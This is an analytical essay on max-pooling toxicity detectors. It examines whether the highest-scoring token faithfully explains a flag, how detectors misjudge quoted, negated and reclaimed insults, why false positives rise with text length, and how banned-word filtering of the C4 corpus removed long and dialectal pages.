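Logistic regression did better on some posts with several insults. In one comment that calls a man a liar, a coward and a clown, it flagged "coward" and "clown", which the joint model classified as harmless. This may be a side effect of max pooling. Once "liar" has a high score, the post error is small, and only the span labels can train the model to find the other two.

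A more basic limitation is that annotators saw three words from the joint model, but only the highest-scoring one determined the post's score. The study therefore shows that people like the model's ranking of words, but it doesn't test the advantage of max pooling, which is that one identifiable token sets the score.

### Does the winning token explain the decision?

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that human judgments and comparisons with human annotations can measure only plausibility, because people don't know how the model works. By that standard, both the user study and the span F1 measure plausibility. This fits Xiang and colleagues'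 definition, under which a model is interpretable if people would consider the words it produces a reasonable justification.

An explanation that is plausible but not faithful can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but inaccurate explanation. A moderator who sees "idiot" highlighted is in a similar position, with less at stake, and will probably accept the flag even if the score came from something else.

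Max pooling seems to avoid this, because the highlighted token's score is the post score. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting such claims of built-in interpretability without testing them, and one of Xiang and colleagues' own examples shows why. In the wrongly flagged sentence about the "brown" man, Xiang and colleagues replaced "suspect" with other nouns and left everything else unchanged:

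| Noun | Score of "brown" |
|---|---|
| scammer | 0.972 |
| prisoner | 0.717 |
| suspect | 0.527 |
| girl | 0.334 |
| mom | 0.141 |

"Brown" has the highest score in every version, so these are also the post scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the first three sentences and clears the last two. It highlights "brown" as the explanation each time, which can't account for the difference. The difference comes from the noun, which the detector never highlights. Even "scammer", an accusation in itself, scores no higher than the "brown" that follows it.

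The model appears to have learned an association between "brown" and nouns that suggest crime, so neither "brown" nor "suspect" fully explains these flags by itself. The detector hardly treats "brown" as toxic beside "mom", but a moderator who saw the flags might conclude that "brown" alone caused them. Highlighting single words works best when each word contributes independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify as an assumption behind many explanation methods. Here the contribution comes from a pair of words, which one highlighted token can't represent.

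Xiang and colleagues think this behaviour can be useful, because a model that infers toxicity from a word's surroundings can, unlike logistic regression, recognise insults that weren't in its training data.

Measurements of BERT suggest that strong influence from other words is normal. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated how much a small change to each input token would alter each of BERT's output vectors, as a share of the total effect from all tokens. After the first layer, a token's own input has a median share of 30.6% of the influence on its vector. After the last layer, whose vectors a max-pooling detector scores, the median is 10.7%. For 30% of tokens, some other token has more influence than the token itself.

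These figures come from BERT before any training on toxicity, and training on span labels may tie scores more closely to individual words. Brunner and colleagues could also still identify the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. So the vector for "brown" can still be identified as "brown" even when most of its content comes from the rest of the sentence.

Another error has the opposite problem, an implausible explanation. The joint model flagged the comment "Should have had the magnificient Doug Ford stump for Smith". BERT's tokeniser had split the misspelled word into pieces, and the piece "nt" scored 0.979. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate "nt" with "ignorant" and "arrogant". But the comment, which ends with "LOL", is also sarcastic, and the model might have reacted to the sarcasm and assigned the score to a nearby token. Scoring the comment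 again with the spelling corrected would help to decide between these explanations, but they report no such test. The highlight is still useful to a developer because it shows that the post's score came from two letters, which the score alone would not reveal.

A common test of faithfulness is to delete the highlighted words and see whether the decision changes. For a max-pooling detector, the result depends partly on the other words in the post. If we delete "idiot" from the post about the mayor and the other scores stay the same, the post score falls from 0.96 to 0.62. That is still above a threshold of 0.5 because of "spineless", so a user who removed the highlighted word would be flagged again.

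Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is perfectly faithful, and prefer to measure how faithful it is for particular kinds of input. For plain insults, the highest-scoring token is probably a good explanation. To find the exceptions, a platform would have to change the surrounding words as well as the highlighted one. Replacing only "brown" with "tall" might well stop the model from flagging the sentence, which would seem to confirm the explanation without revealing the model's reliance on "suspect".

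## Posts less toxic than their worst phrase: quotation, denial and friendly swearing

Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that a non-toxic post may contain spans that are toxic in other posts. Such a post contradicts the lower-bound premise only if the span is also toxic in that post. In "Nobody should call the referee an idiot", the word "idiot" insults no one. If we conclude that the post has no toxic span, the premise still holds, and a detector that flags the post has scored "idiot" wrongly.

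The invented posts below cover seven common cases.

| Case | Example | Is the word toxic in this post? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting an insult to condemn it | Calling the referee an "idiot" was out of line. | No, only in the remark that the post quotes |
| Reporting what someone said | My boss called me an idiot today. | No, unless the writer agrees with the insult |
| Denying it | You're not stupid, the form is confusing. | No, though it would be in "I'm not saying you're stupid, but..." |
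| Discussing the word | Does "moron" have one r or two? | No |
| Reclaimed term within a group | Lovely evening with my queer friends. | Not if the writer belongs to the group |
| Swearing in praise | That was a damn good article. | It insults nobody, but some readers dislike the word |
| Insult aimed at no one | The stupid printer has jammed again. | Slightly rude at most, though it would insult a person |

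Raters might disagree about the swearing and the printer, because Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness and doesn't require a victim. A reclaimed term is a slur that a group has turned into a friendly or proud name for itself. Whether it is toxic depends on who is writing, and the detector usually lacks that information.

None of the seven is a clear counterexample to the premise if every word is scored accurately in the context of its post. A better counterexample is "You're an idiot. Sorry, that was unfair, you were right about the budget." The first sentence insults a real person, but many readers would find the whole post milder than that sentence alone. A max-pooling detector would overrate this post even if it scored the insult accurately. It could score the post correctly only by letting the apology lower the score of "idiot", which would make that score too low for the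 insult itself.

Apologies like that are probably much rarer than quotations and denials. For the seven ordinary cases, the practical question is whether detectors score the words correctly.

### Using a word and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give this example in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They count words as mentioned if the sentence refers to a property of the words themselves, such as their spelling or who said them.

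Quoting, reporting and discussing an insult are all ways of mentioning it. "You're not stupid" instead uses "stupid" in the ordinary way and denies that it applies. Someone who praises "a damn good article" or curses a printer is also using the swear word. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that false alarms over swear words and dialect also come from confusing use with mention. This seems too broad, because a detector could learn the distinction perfectly and still flag a post that curses a printer.

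Their main concern is counterspeech, posts that challenge hateful or false ones and often have to repeat what they oppose. In one of their pairs, a post calls feminism a divisive force in society, and the reply repeats the phrase to say that people come to believe this if they read only feminism's critics. Across 1,826 such pairs, the longest run of text that a post and its reply share averages 3.44 words. The shared phrase gives a token-level detector the same tokens in both posts, so any difference between their scores has to come from the surrounding words.

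Gligorić and colleagues ran several detectors on hateful statements and on replies that human experts had written to them. Perspective API's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies and missed 37% of the hateful statements. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, flagged 8.9% of the replies and missed 20% of the hateful statements. GPT-4 also mistook 20% of mentions for uses when asked whether a text used hateful language or mentioned it.

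The two kinds of mistake tended to occur on the same replies. In the tests on hate speech and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for uses, and 4.5% of the others. This fits the idea that confusing mention with use causes the false alarms, but some replies may be hard to understand and cause both mistakes.

Quotation marks didn't help, which is surprising since they are the clearest written sign of a mention. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. Judging from these percentages, the sample had 90 replies and only seven of them had quotation marks, so the difference could easily be chance. The misinformation test showed a similar gap, 25% against 9.8%, on a larger sample. Gligorić and colleagues think that people quote word for word when the original is especially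 severe. If so, the quoted text gives the detector stronger words to react to, even though readers can see from the quotation marks that the writer is keeping a distance. Many informal posts don't use quotation marks for mentions.

GPT-4 applied the distinction much more reliably when the prompt explained it, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. It then flagged 1.6% of the replies instead of 8.9%, and its detection rate for hateful statements fell only from 80% to 77.6%.

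### HateCheck and the early detectors

Gligorić and colleagues' replies vary in wording, topic and length, so it is hard to tell what caused a false alarm. An earlier test, *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), isolates the causes. It has 3,728 short English posts in 29 groups, 18 of them hateful and 11 not. Each harmless post is a slightly changed version of a hateful one, so "I hate immigrants" has the counterpart "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every post, and Röttger and colleagues removed those with doubtful labels.

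They tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity and two BERT models they had trained on different collections of tweets, named here after the collections' first authors. The table gives the percentage of harmless posts that each detector flagged, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Harmless posts | Example from HateCheck | Perspective | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
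| Condemning hate by quoting it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 84.4 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| Condemning hate without a quotation | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 81.6 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 96.2 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | (a slur in a friendly or proud sense) | 71.6 | 60.5 | 66.7 |
| Other meanings of a slur | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 36.7 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
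| Profanity | "Sh*t, I forgot my keys" | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Abuse of objects | "I really can't stand cauliflower." | 4.6 | 12.3 | 15.4 |

These results date from December 2020 and are weak evidence about current models. Swearing caused few errors, partly because HateCheck tests for hate, meaning abuse of a protected group such as women or Muslims. A detector of general rudeness would have more reason to flag profanity. Negation was the worst case, with Perspective flagging almost every post that said a group did not deserve harm.

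The detectors also failed to separate reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. Perspective flagged 72% of the posts with reclaimed slurs but only 66% of the posts that used a slur to express hate. For the BERT model trained on Founta's tweets, the figures were 67% and 41%. The two groups contain different mixes of slurs, so we can't conclude that a friendly context raised the scores, but there is no sign that it lowered them. Even SiftNinja, a commercial filter that missed 91% of all hateful posts, flagged 81.5% of the posts with reclaimed slurs.

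HateCheck's posts average nine words and are difficult by design, so a detector that fails on 84% of the quotations in HateCheck won't necessarily fail on 84% of those in a comment section. The table also doesn't measure how much harm comes from taking a maximum, because the BERT models got these cases wrong even though they were trained to classify each post as a whole and could use the rest of the sentence when scoring an insult.

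### The same cases since 2025

Newer models can still fail on quoted hate. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three small open models. The best, Meta's Llama-3-8B, misclassified 93.75% of a group of posts that oppose hate, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!"

Another of the models, Mistral-7B, misclassified 34.8% of the harmless posts that look hateful. Melis and colleagues added a definition to the prompt, with an exception for content that is offensive without being hateful. With that definition, the error rate on these posts fell to 23.3%, but the error rate on hateful posts with disguised spellings rose from 20.8% to 29.2%.

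Commercial services have similar weaknesses. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw during 2024. They conclude that the services flag too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs. On comments from Civil Comments, the overall false positive rate was 3.3% for Jigsaw's Perspective, 17.1% for OpenAI and 58.4% for Google's language service. On HateXplain, a set of shorter posts with explicit language, all five services had rates of at least 41%. These rates depend partly on the threshold, which the customer can change.

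Profanity may still cause false alarms. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate detectors on text written by language models, gives one example, which isn't enough to estimate an error rate, of OpenAI's moderation model flagging a harmless text that contained swearing. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its non-hateful texts in that test, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, so the problem would come up more often with GPT-4's writing.

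Detectors also flag refutations written by language models. *DART* (2026) describes a way of training these models to answer questions about differences between social groups. In a subset chosen because its hate scores had increased the most, the training raised the share of appropriate answers from 61% to 91%, but the share that a hate detector flagged also rose, from 28% to 68%. Because of how the subset was chosen, 68% is far from typical. After another model rewrote the answers, the detector still flagged 46% of them. The researchers argue that a good answer sometimes has to name the group or state the harmful claim that it rejects.

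*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) found the opposite kind of error. Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, with the same slur against women in both. One sentence says that a woman "was called" the slur, and the other says that calling her that is wrong. They hid the slur so that their simple classifiers had to rely on the surrounding words. The best classifier cleared all 72 sentences that condemned the slur but missed 14 of the 72 that they considered misogynistic.

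Words like "galat", meaning "wrong", seem to be enough to recognise an open condemnation, but subtler counterspeech may not contain one. Yadav and Bhardwaj's labels are also questionable. They count "She was called [slur]" as misogynistic use, but the sentence reports what somebody else said, and a woman describing her own harassment could write much the same thing. It is a mention by Gligorić and colleagues' definition. A classifier marked wrong for not flagging such a sentence may have classified it correctly.

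They also report a perfect score for a large language model, but present it as a ceiling for the benchmark and leave independent testing to others. The score is therefore weak evidence that current models have solved the problem, though the strongest ones may well handle sentences this simple now.

### Who gets flagged

These errors mostly affect people who talk about abuse or belong to the groups it targets. Röttger and colleagues based HateCheck's cases partly on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had been targets of it themselves. Several worried about counterspeech, and one said that systems flag people who quote someone to call that person out.

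The error rate also depends on which group the post discusses. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people, 9.1% of those defending people of colour and 1.2% of those defending women. In one test in *Lost in Moderation*, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 of them were.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, study reclaimed slurs using 300 posts that each contain the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community labelled each post, and they judged about 59% to be reclaimed uses. Chance and Chang then tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, mostly from 2024.

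Labeling every post as reclaimed use would be correct about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, partly because it was designed for a different task, checking requests to chatbots.

The systems did worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the community's labels on a scale where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below 0, and the best reached only 0.04. Agreement was highest for the sexist slur, whose friendly use is also common outside the group it once targeted. They can't say whether the gap comes from the training data, the labels or something else, but as a result the systems flag Black users' ordinary speech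 most often.

Dialect can produce the same effect without any slur. *Lost in Moderation* cites a study by Sap and colleagues, which found that typical features of African American English correlate more strongly with hate speech than those of what the study calls white-aligned English. A detector trained on data with this correlation can learn to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. Xiang and colleagues mention that older detectors treated slurs that are harmless among Black speakers as strong evidence of toxicity, but they don't test whether their own model is any better.

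Max pooling could make this worse, because one common dialect word with too high a toxicity score is enough to flag a friendly post. People who use the word every day would be flagged repeatedly, while other users would hardly notice the error.

### Can the token score take care of it?

A defender of max pooling can reply that these failures come from the token scores, not the maximum. A token score that accounts for context should be low for a quoted insult, in which case the maximum is also low and the post passes.

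Xiang and colleagues' results give some support to this. Their joint BERT model classified two comments as non-toxic, one that says "It sucks being in the minority" and another that repeats a crude newspaper headline. Raters had labelled both as toxic, so they count as misses, but Xiang and colleagues reasonably doubt that either writer meant to be toxic. Training on insults in harmless contexts probably helped the joint model. The two BERT models in HateCheck had no training set designed for this purpose, and Röttger and colleagues expect these models would improve with more examples of counterspeech, negated hate and reclaimed slurs.

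So the reply is probably right about plain quotations and denials, provided that the training data contain enough of them. It's harder to say how far it is right, because Xiang and colleagues give one overall false positive rate for their difficult posts, without separating quotations, denials and other types. A model could do well on "don't feed the trolls" and badly on "Statements like that are hurtful", and the overall rate wouldn't show it. Context can also lower a score too little to change the result, as in the sentence about the "brown" man, where the word "never" lowered the score but left it above the threshold.

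Running the model on HateCheck would answer part of the question. It would be useful to record the insulting word's score in each pair of posts, because if the two scores barely differ, the model isn't using the context that the reply depends on.

Reclaimed terms are a harder problem for the defender. Chance and Chang's annotators assumed, when labelling the posts, that the writer belonged to the group, but a detector that reads only the post often cannot determine whether this is true. The same sentence can be affectionate from one person and hostile from another, so no score computed from the text alone, whether for a token or the whole post, can be right in both cases. The detector would need information about the writer or the conversation, and collecting users' race or sexuality for this purpose would create its own problems.

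A language model that takes instructions is also easier to correct than a max-pooling detector. Gligorić and colleagues corrected most of GPT-4's false alarms by changing the prompt. Xiang and colleagues' max-pooling model has no prompt, so a platform would have to collect new examples and retrain it.

Instructions don't always improve a model's judgment, however. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy for Google's moderation model ShieldGemma, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's average score for reclaimed uses fell by 0.13, and its F1 for recognising them rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average score for derogatory uses also fell, by 0.06. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses might mean the model did get slightly better at this, or those scores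 might have had more room to fall.

### Banning a word whatever its use

A platform may not want its detector to make these distinctions. It can forbid certain words outright, even in quotations and among friends. Every post containing a forbidden word then breaks the rules, so the lower-bound premise holds by definition.

There are good reasons for such a rule. A slur can hurt a reader even in quotation marks, so Röttger and colleagues replace the first vowel of each slur with an asterisk, although their paper only mentions slurs and doesn't use them. A strict rule is also easier to apply consistently and harder to evade. Gligorić and colleagues warn that an exemption for mentions could let people spread harmful content in the form of counterspeech.

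But the rule makes sense only for a short list of words. A ban on "idiot" would remove the post about the boss, along with many other people's accounts of being bullied. For the words that do belong on the list, a plain word list would enforce the ban more reliably than a contextual model, which might lower a forbidden word's score in a friendly sentence. It would also need almost no compute.

Published policies often don't ban words outright. At the time of Gligorić and colleagues' study, TikTok's harassment rules made an exception for counterspeech that didn't itself harass anyone, and Facebook advised publishers on how to write counterspeech that its systems wouldn't misclassify as hate. The policy behind Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang point out that a friendly reclaimed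 slur does neither. Yet the model put reclaimed and derogatory uses into largely the same categories, most often hate, which is close to enforcing a word ban that the policy doesn't contain.

A platform that wants a word ban also has to change how it tests its detector. Civil Comments' labels record whether readers found a post toxic, while a ban depends only on whether the post contains a banned word. If a platform banned the 62 terms that Xiang and colleagues used to pick their 8,000 difficult posts, every one of those posts would become a violation, and clearing them, which now counts as correct, would count as an error.

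## False positives on long posts

A max-pooling detector can flag a post because of a harmless word, even if the post contains no insults or slurs. Xiang and colleagues' model, for example, gave a score of 0.979 to the last two letters of "magnificient". Any single token is unlikely to cause such an error, but one error is enough to flag a post, so false positives become more likely as posts get longer. Long posts are also where highlighted words should help moderators most.

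### One error in a thousand tokens

Suppose that each token of a harmless post has a probability p of scoring above the threshold by mistake, independently of the others. One token stays below the threshold with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. Max pooling flags the post in every other case, so

false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless tokens. The table shows how this error rate affects whole posts of different lengths. The precision column assumes that 8% of posts are toxic, as in Civil Comments, and that the detector catches 90% of them at every length. The last column gives the token error rate that would keep the false positive rate for posts at 1%.

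| Tokens in post | False positive rate | Precision | Token error rate needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 80% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 30% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 11% | 1 in 100,000 |

For short posts, the false positive rate is close to n × p, the number of tokens times the chance of wrongly flagging each one, so doubling the length nearly doubles the rate. At p = 0.001, a harmless post of 1,000 tokens has one wrongly flagged token on average. Some posts have several and others have none, so the false positive rate at that length is 63.2% rather than 100%.

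Accidental flags also inflate measured recall. A detector that never recognised a real insult would still flag about 63% of toxic posts with 1,000 tokens, highlighting the wrong word each time.

The value of p for a real detector is hard to estimate. Xiang and colleagues' joint BERT model flagged 12.1% of the harmless posts in its test. *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) reports that Civil Comments posts average about 51 words. If all of the model's wrong flags were chance errors spread over 51 tokens, p would be about 0.0025. The rate for ordinary words is probably well below that, because many of the test posts contained insults that Xiang and colleagues had chosen to cause errors. A value of 0.001 may be too high, but it is not unreasonable.

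In medical imaging, n can be much larger. For *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020), Gildenblat, Ben-Shaul and colleagues cut 270 scanned tissue slides into roughly 4 million small tiles, or about 15,000 per slide. A slide counts as positive if any tile shows a tumour. With that many tiles, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per tile would flag more than three quarters of healthy slides, assuming the errors are independent. Gildenblat and colleagues warn that under max pooling, a single healthy tile with a high score can make the whole slide a false positive.

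### Errors that come in clusters

The formula's weakest assumption is that errors on different tokens are independent, which makes its false positive rates for long posts too high. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so when BERT scores one word too high, it often scores nearby words too high as well. When the same number of errors is clustered, more posts have none. For example, if errors always came in runs of 20, a post of 1,000 tokens would behave like one with 50 independent tokens, and its false positive rate would be 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%.

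The false positive rate still rises with length in this version. With the same runs of 20, it is 1.0% at 200 tokens and 22.1% at 5,000. The rate stops rising only if one misreading affects every token in the post, however long the post is.

It is an open question how strongly real token scores cluster. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated text, simulates scores with a correlation of 0.3 between adjacent tokens. Averaging 1,000 of these scores is equivalent to averaging about 540 independent ones. This figure doesn't apply to the maximum, which depends on how the few highest scores cluster, and they can cluster quite differently from scores overall.

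Errors can also cluster by topic, since a post about a murder trial has more words that a detector might mistake for threats than a post about gardening does. Suppose half of all harmless posts have a p of 0.002 and the other half have no errors. The average is still 0.001, but at 1,000 tokens the detector flags 43% of harmless posts instead of 63%. Nearly all the harm falls on people who write about difficult topics, because the detector flags 86% of their 1,000-token posts.

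Training should also reduce the problem, because it lowers the highest token score in each harmless post. Long harmless posts tend to have higher maxima, so they produce larger errors, and training on them pushes p down. Short comments have this effect only weakly. At 51 tokens, a p of 0.001 produces a false positive rate of only 5%, even if errors are independent, and reducing other errors may lower the training loss more.

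If each non-toxic token has a probability p = 0.001 of being wrongly flagged, and these errors are independent, Xiang and colleagues' limit of 256 tokens per post would cap the false positive rate for posts at 22.6%.

### More text, more real toxicity

Long posts have more room for real insults, so a detector that flags more of them isn't necessarily making more mistakes. Imagine two websites on which 5% of short posts are toxic. Both use detectors that catch 90% of toxic posts and wrongly flag 2% of short harmless ones, so each flags 6.4% of all short posts. On long posts, both flag 19.6%. These are the results for 1,000 long posts on each site:

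| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 200 | 50 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 16 | 151 |
| False positive rate | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Precision | 92% | 23% |

Site A's long posts are more toxic than its short ones, and its detector works equally well on both. Site B's long posts are no more toxic than its short ones, and most of the flags are wrong. Because the flag rates are identical, a site can tell which situation it is in only by having people label a sample of posts in each length band and calculating the false positive rate for each band.

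The false positive rate on long posts mixes two kinds of error. In the first, the detector gives a harmless token a high score by chance, which is more likely in a post with more tokens. In the second, the phrase it flags is rude, but raters judge the post as a whole and may forgive a phrase in a thoughtful essay that they would call toxic in a one-line reply. Reducing token errors wouldn't help with the second kind, because the premise that a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic word has failed. The highlighted words should show which kind is more common. If they are mostly fragments like "nt", the problem is chance, and if they are mostly words like "idiot", readers are probably forgiving real insults.

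### Measurements on longer texts

The posts in the usual test data are too short to reveal much about false positives on long posts. The English posts that Pavlopoulos and colleagues annotated for toxic spans average 208 characters, and none has more than 1,000. The Urdu posts in *MUTEX* average seven to nine tokens. At eight tokens, a p of 0.001 gives a false positive rate of 0.8%, which would be hard to notice. Xiang and colleagues left toxicity detection in long sequences to future work.

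The closest direct test concerns chatbot replies rather than posts. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a detector that reads a language model's internal activations while the model writes a reply, and they compare it with an earlier detector called Kelp. In their streaming test, either detector flags a reply if its running score crosses a threshold at any token. TRACE computes its running score after t tokens as

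risk = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)...(1 − q_t)

where q_i is a probability that it assigns to the i-th token. This is the length formula with a separate probability for each token, and the risk can never fall as the reply gets longer.

Garg and colleagues set detector thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate on validation data and sorted safe replies by length into five equal groups. In S-Eval, one of their two collections of replies, the longest fifth contained most of each detector's false positives. If the overall rate was exactly 5%, the rate in that group was above 12.5%, and the average for the other four was below 3.2%. Results on the other collection, WildGuard, were less uniform.

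The S-Eval result is what the formula predicts, but the content of the replies could also explain it. Depending on the model that wrote them, between 50% and 85% of the safe S-Eval replies were refusals. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as safe, so the longest safe replies were probably the ones that discussed a risky subject. Refusals made up only 23% to 31% of the safe WildGuard replies, which may be why length mattered less there.

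Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem by using the same replies twice. Kelp produces both a running score and a verdict on the completed reply. In all six combinations of language model and collection, its false positive rate was higher when a single threshold crossing anywhere in the reply was enough to flag it than when only the final verdict counted. On WildGuard replies from the model Qwen3-8B, for example, the rate rose from 2.6% to 7.5%. TRACE's rates barely changed and in most cases fell slightly. TRACE's training penalises a high final risk on safe replies, which should lower token probabilities especially in long safe replies. This may explain why its rates barely changed, although the two systems also differ in other ways. Long harmless posts in the training data may have the same effect on a max-pooling detector.

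The paper also includes a simple baseline, DiffMean, that does use max pooling. It measures how far each token's activation points in one fixed direction and takes the highest value. DiffMean flagged 23% to 26% of the safe WildGuard replies. Many of these false positives probably come from its crude token scores, since it also ranked replies much less accurately than the other two detectors.

Television transcripts are much longer than any of these texts. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) collected transcripts of three American news programmes for 17 days in February 2019 and ran Perspective on every speaker's turn. On PBS NewsHour, an average of 1.41 turns per show scored 0.5 or higher, while a human reader marked only 0.29 turns per show as uncivil. Hede and colleagues counted turns and did not take a maximum, but we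 can estimate its effect from their figures. Perspective flagged about 24 turns across the 17 PBS shows. If these were distributed at random, scoring each show by its most toxic turn would flag about 13 shows, whereas the reader found something uncivil in at most five.

Some of the extra flags may reflect the reader's stricter standard, since the reader was looking for particularly uncivil turns. But Hede and colleagues also ran Perspective on passages of about 200 words, scoring each as a whole, and only one of the passages that raters considered civil or borderline scored above 0.5. A detector can therefore look precise on a minute of television and still flag most hour-long programmes if a single turn is enough to flag the whole programme.

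To find the words behind the errors, Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the transcripts into five neutral sentences, such as "You didn't write [word]." About 50 inoffensive words, including "Muslim", "gay", "killed" and "shooting", gave at least one sentence a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. Another 325, including "president", "war" and "children", raised the average score noticeably without reaching 0.5. These counts don't give an error rate for ordinary vocabulary, because the researchers chose words that contributed a lot to the scores. But the errors concentrate on certain subjects, and an hour of news is likely to cover at least one of them.

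Perspective's whole-text scores behave differently from a maximum. For *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), researchers prompted ChatGPT for insults and varied the length of the replies. The average Perspective score was 0.478 for replies of about 20 words and 0.463 for those of about 74 words. Repeating the short replies 25 times raised their scores slightly. These replies were meant to be insulting, so the experiment can't measure false positives.

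Whole-text scores may be less reliable on short texts than on long ones. Borkan and colleagues found that an older Perspective model's bias against identity terms was stronger in short comments, where one word makes up more of the text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Perspective agreed poorly with human raters on texts of under 50 words that a language model had written in response to toxic prompts. A max-pooling detector should instead do worse on long posts, so good results for whole-text scores on long posts are not evidence that max pooling would do well on them.

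### One listed word removes the page

Banned-word lists are the extreme case of max pooling. Every listed word scores 1, every other word scores 0, and the text gets the score of its highest-scoring word. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text that researchers have used to train language models such as T5, was filtered this way. The filter discarded every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, which are only a few words long.

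Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this filter:

| | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the word filter | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |
| Kept | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |

The filter removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the average removed page was more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. If every word on the web had the same small chance of being on the list, a page's risk of removal would be roughly proportional to its length, which could explain the gap. But the totals don't rule out other causes. For example, pornographic stories may be longer than most web pages.

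Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 pages the filter had removed by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The filter presumably removed most of the remaining 69% because it ignores context, and a long medical article has many chances to use a listed word such as "sex".

The filter also removed some groups' writing more often than others'. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model trained on tweets. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. It was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and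 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. They did not compare pages of equal length, so length may explain some of the differences between dialects, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between 42% and 6.2%, especially since the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use in a friendly way.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with word lists. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later collection whose filter checked each page's web address, instead of its text, for listed words weighted by severity. It also blocked 4.6 million domains. A web address contains only a handful of words, so there are few chances for an accidental match.

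Another option is to filter smaller units. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports that removing whole documents with a Perspective score above 0.5 made a language model 4.6% less likely to produce toxic text, while replacing individual training samples that scored above 0.5 made it 16% less likely. The second method affected a larger share of the data (4.14% of samples compared with 2.5% of documents), so unit size may not fully explain the difference.

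### Thresholds that depend on length

A platform can keep max pooling and raise the threshold as posts get longer. The false positive rate stays at 1% only if the share of harmless tokens scoring above the threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tokens in the post. Statisticians make the same adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, when they run many tests at once.

Longer posts need a higher threshold, and the size of the increase depends on how quickly high scores become rare among harmless tokens. Suppose 1 harmless token in 1,000 scores above 0.5, 1 in 10,000 above 0.6 and 1 in 100,000 above 0.7. If errors are independent, keeping the false positive rate near 1% requires a threshold of about 0.53 for posts of 20 tokens, 0.63 for 200 and 0.70 for 1,000.

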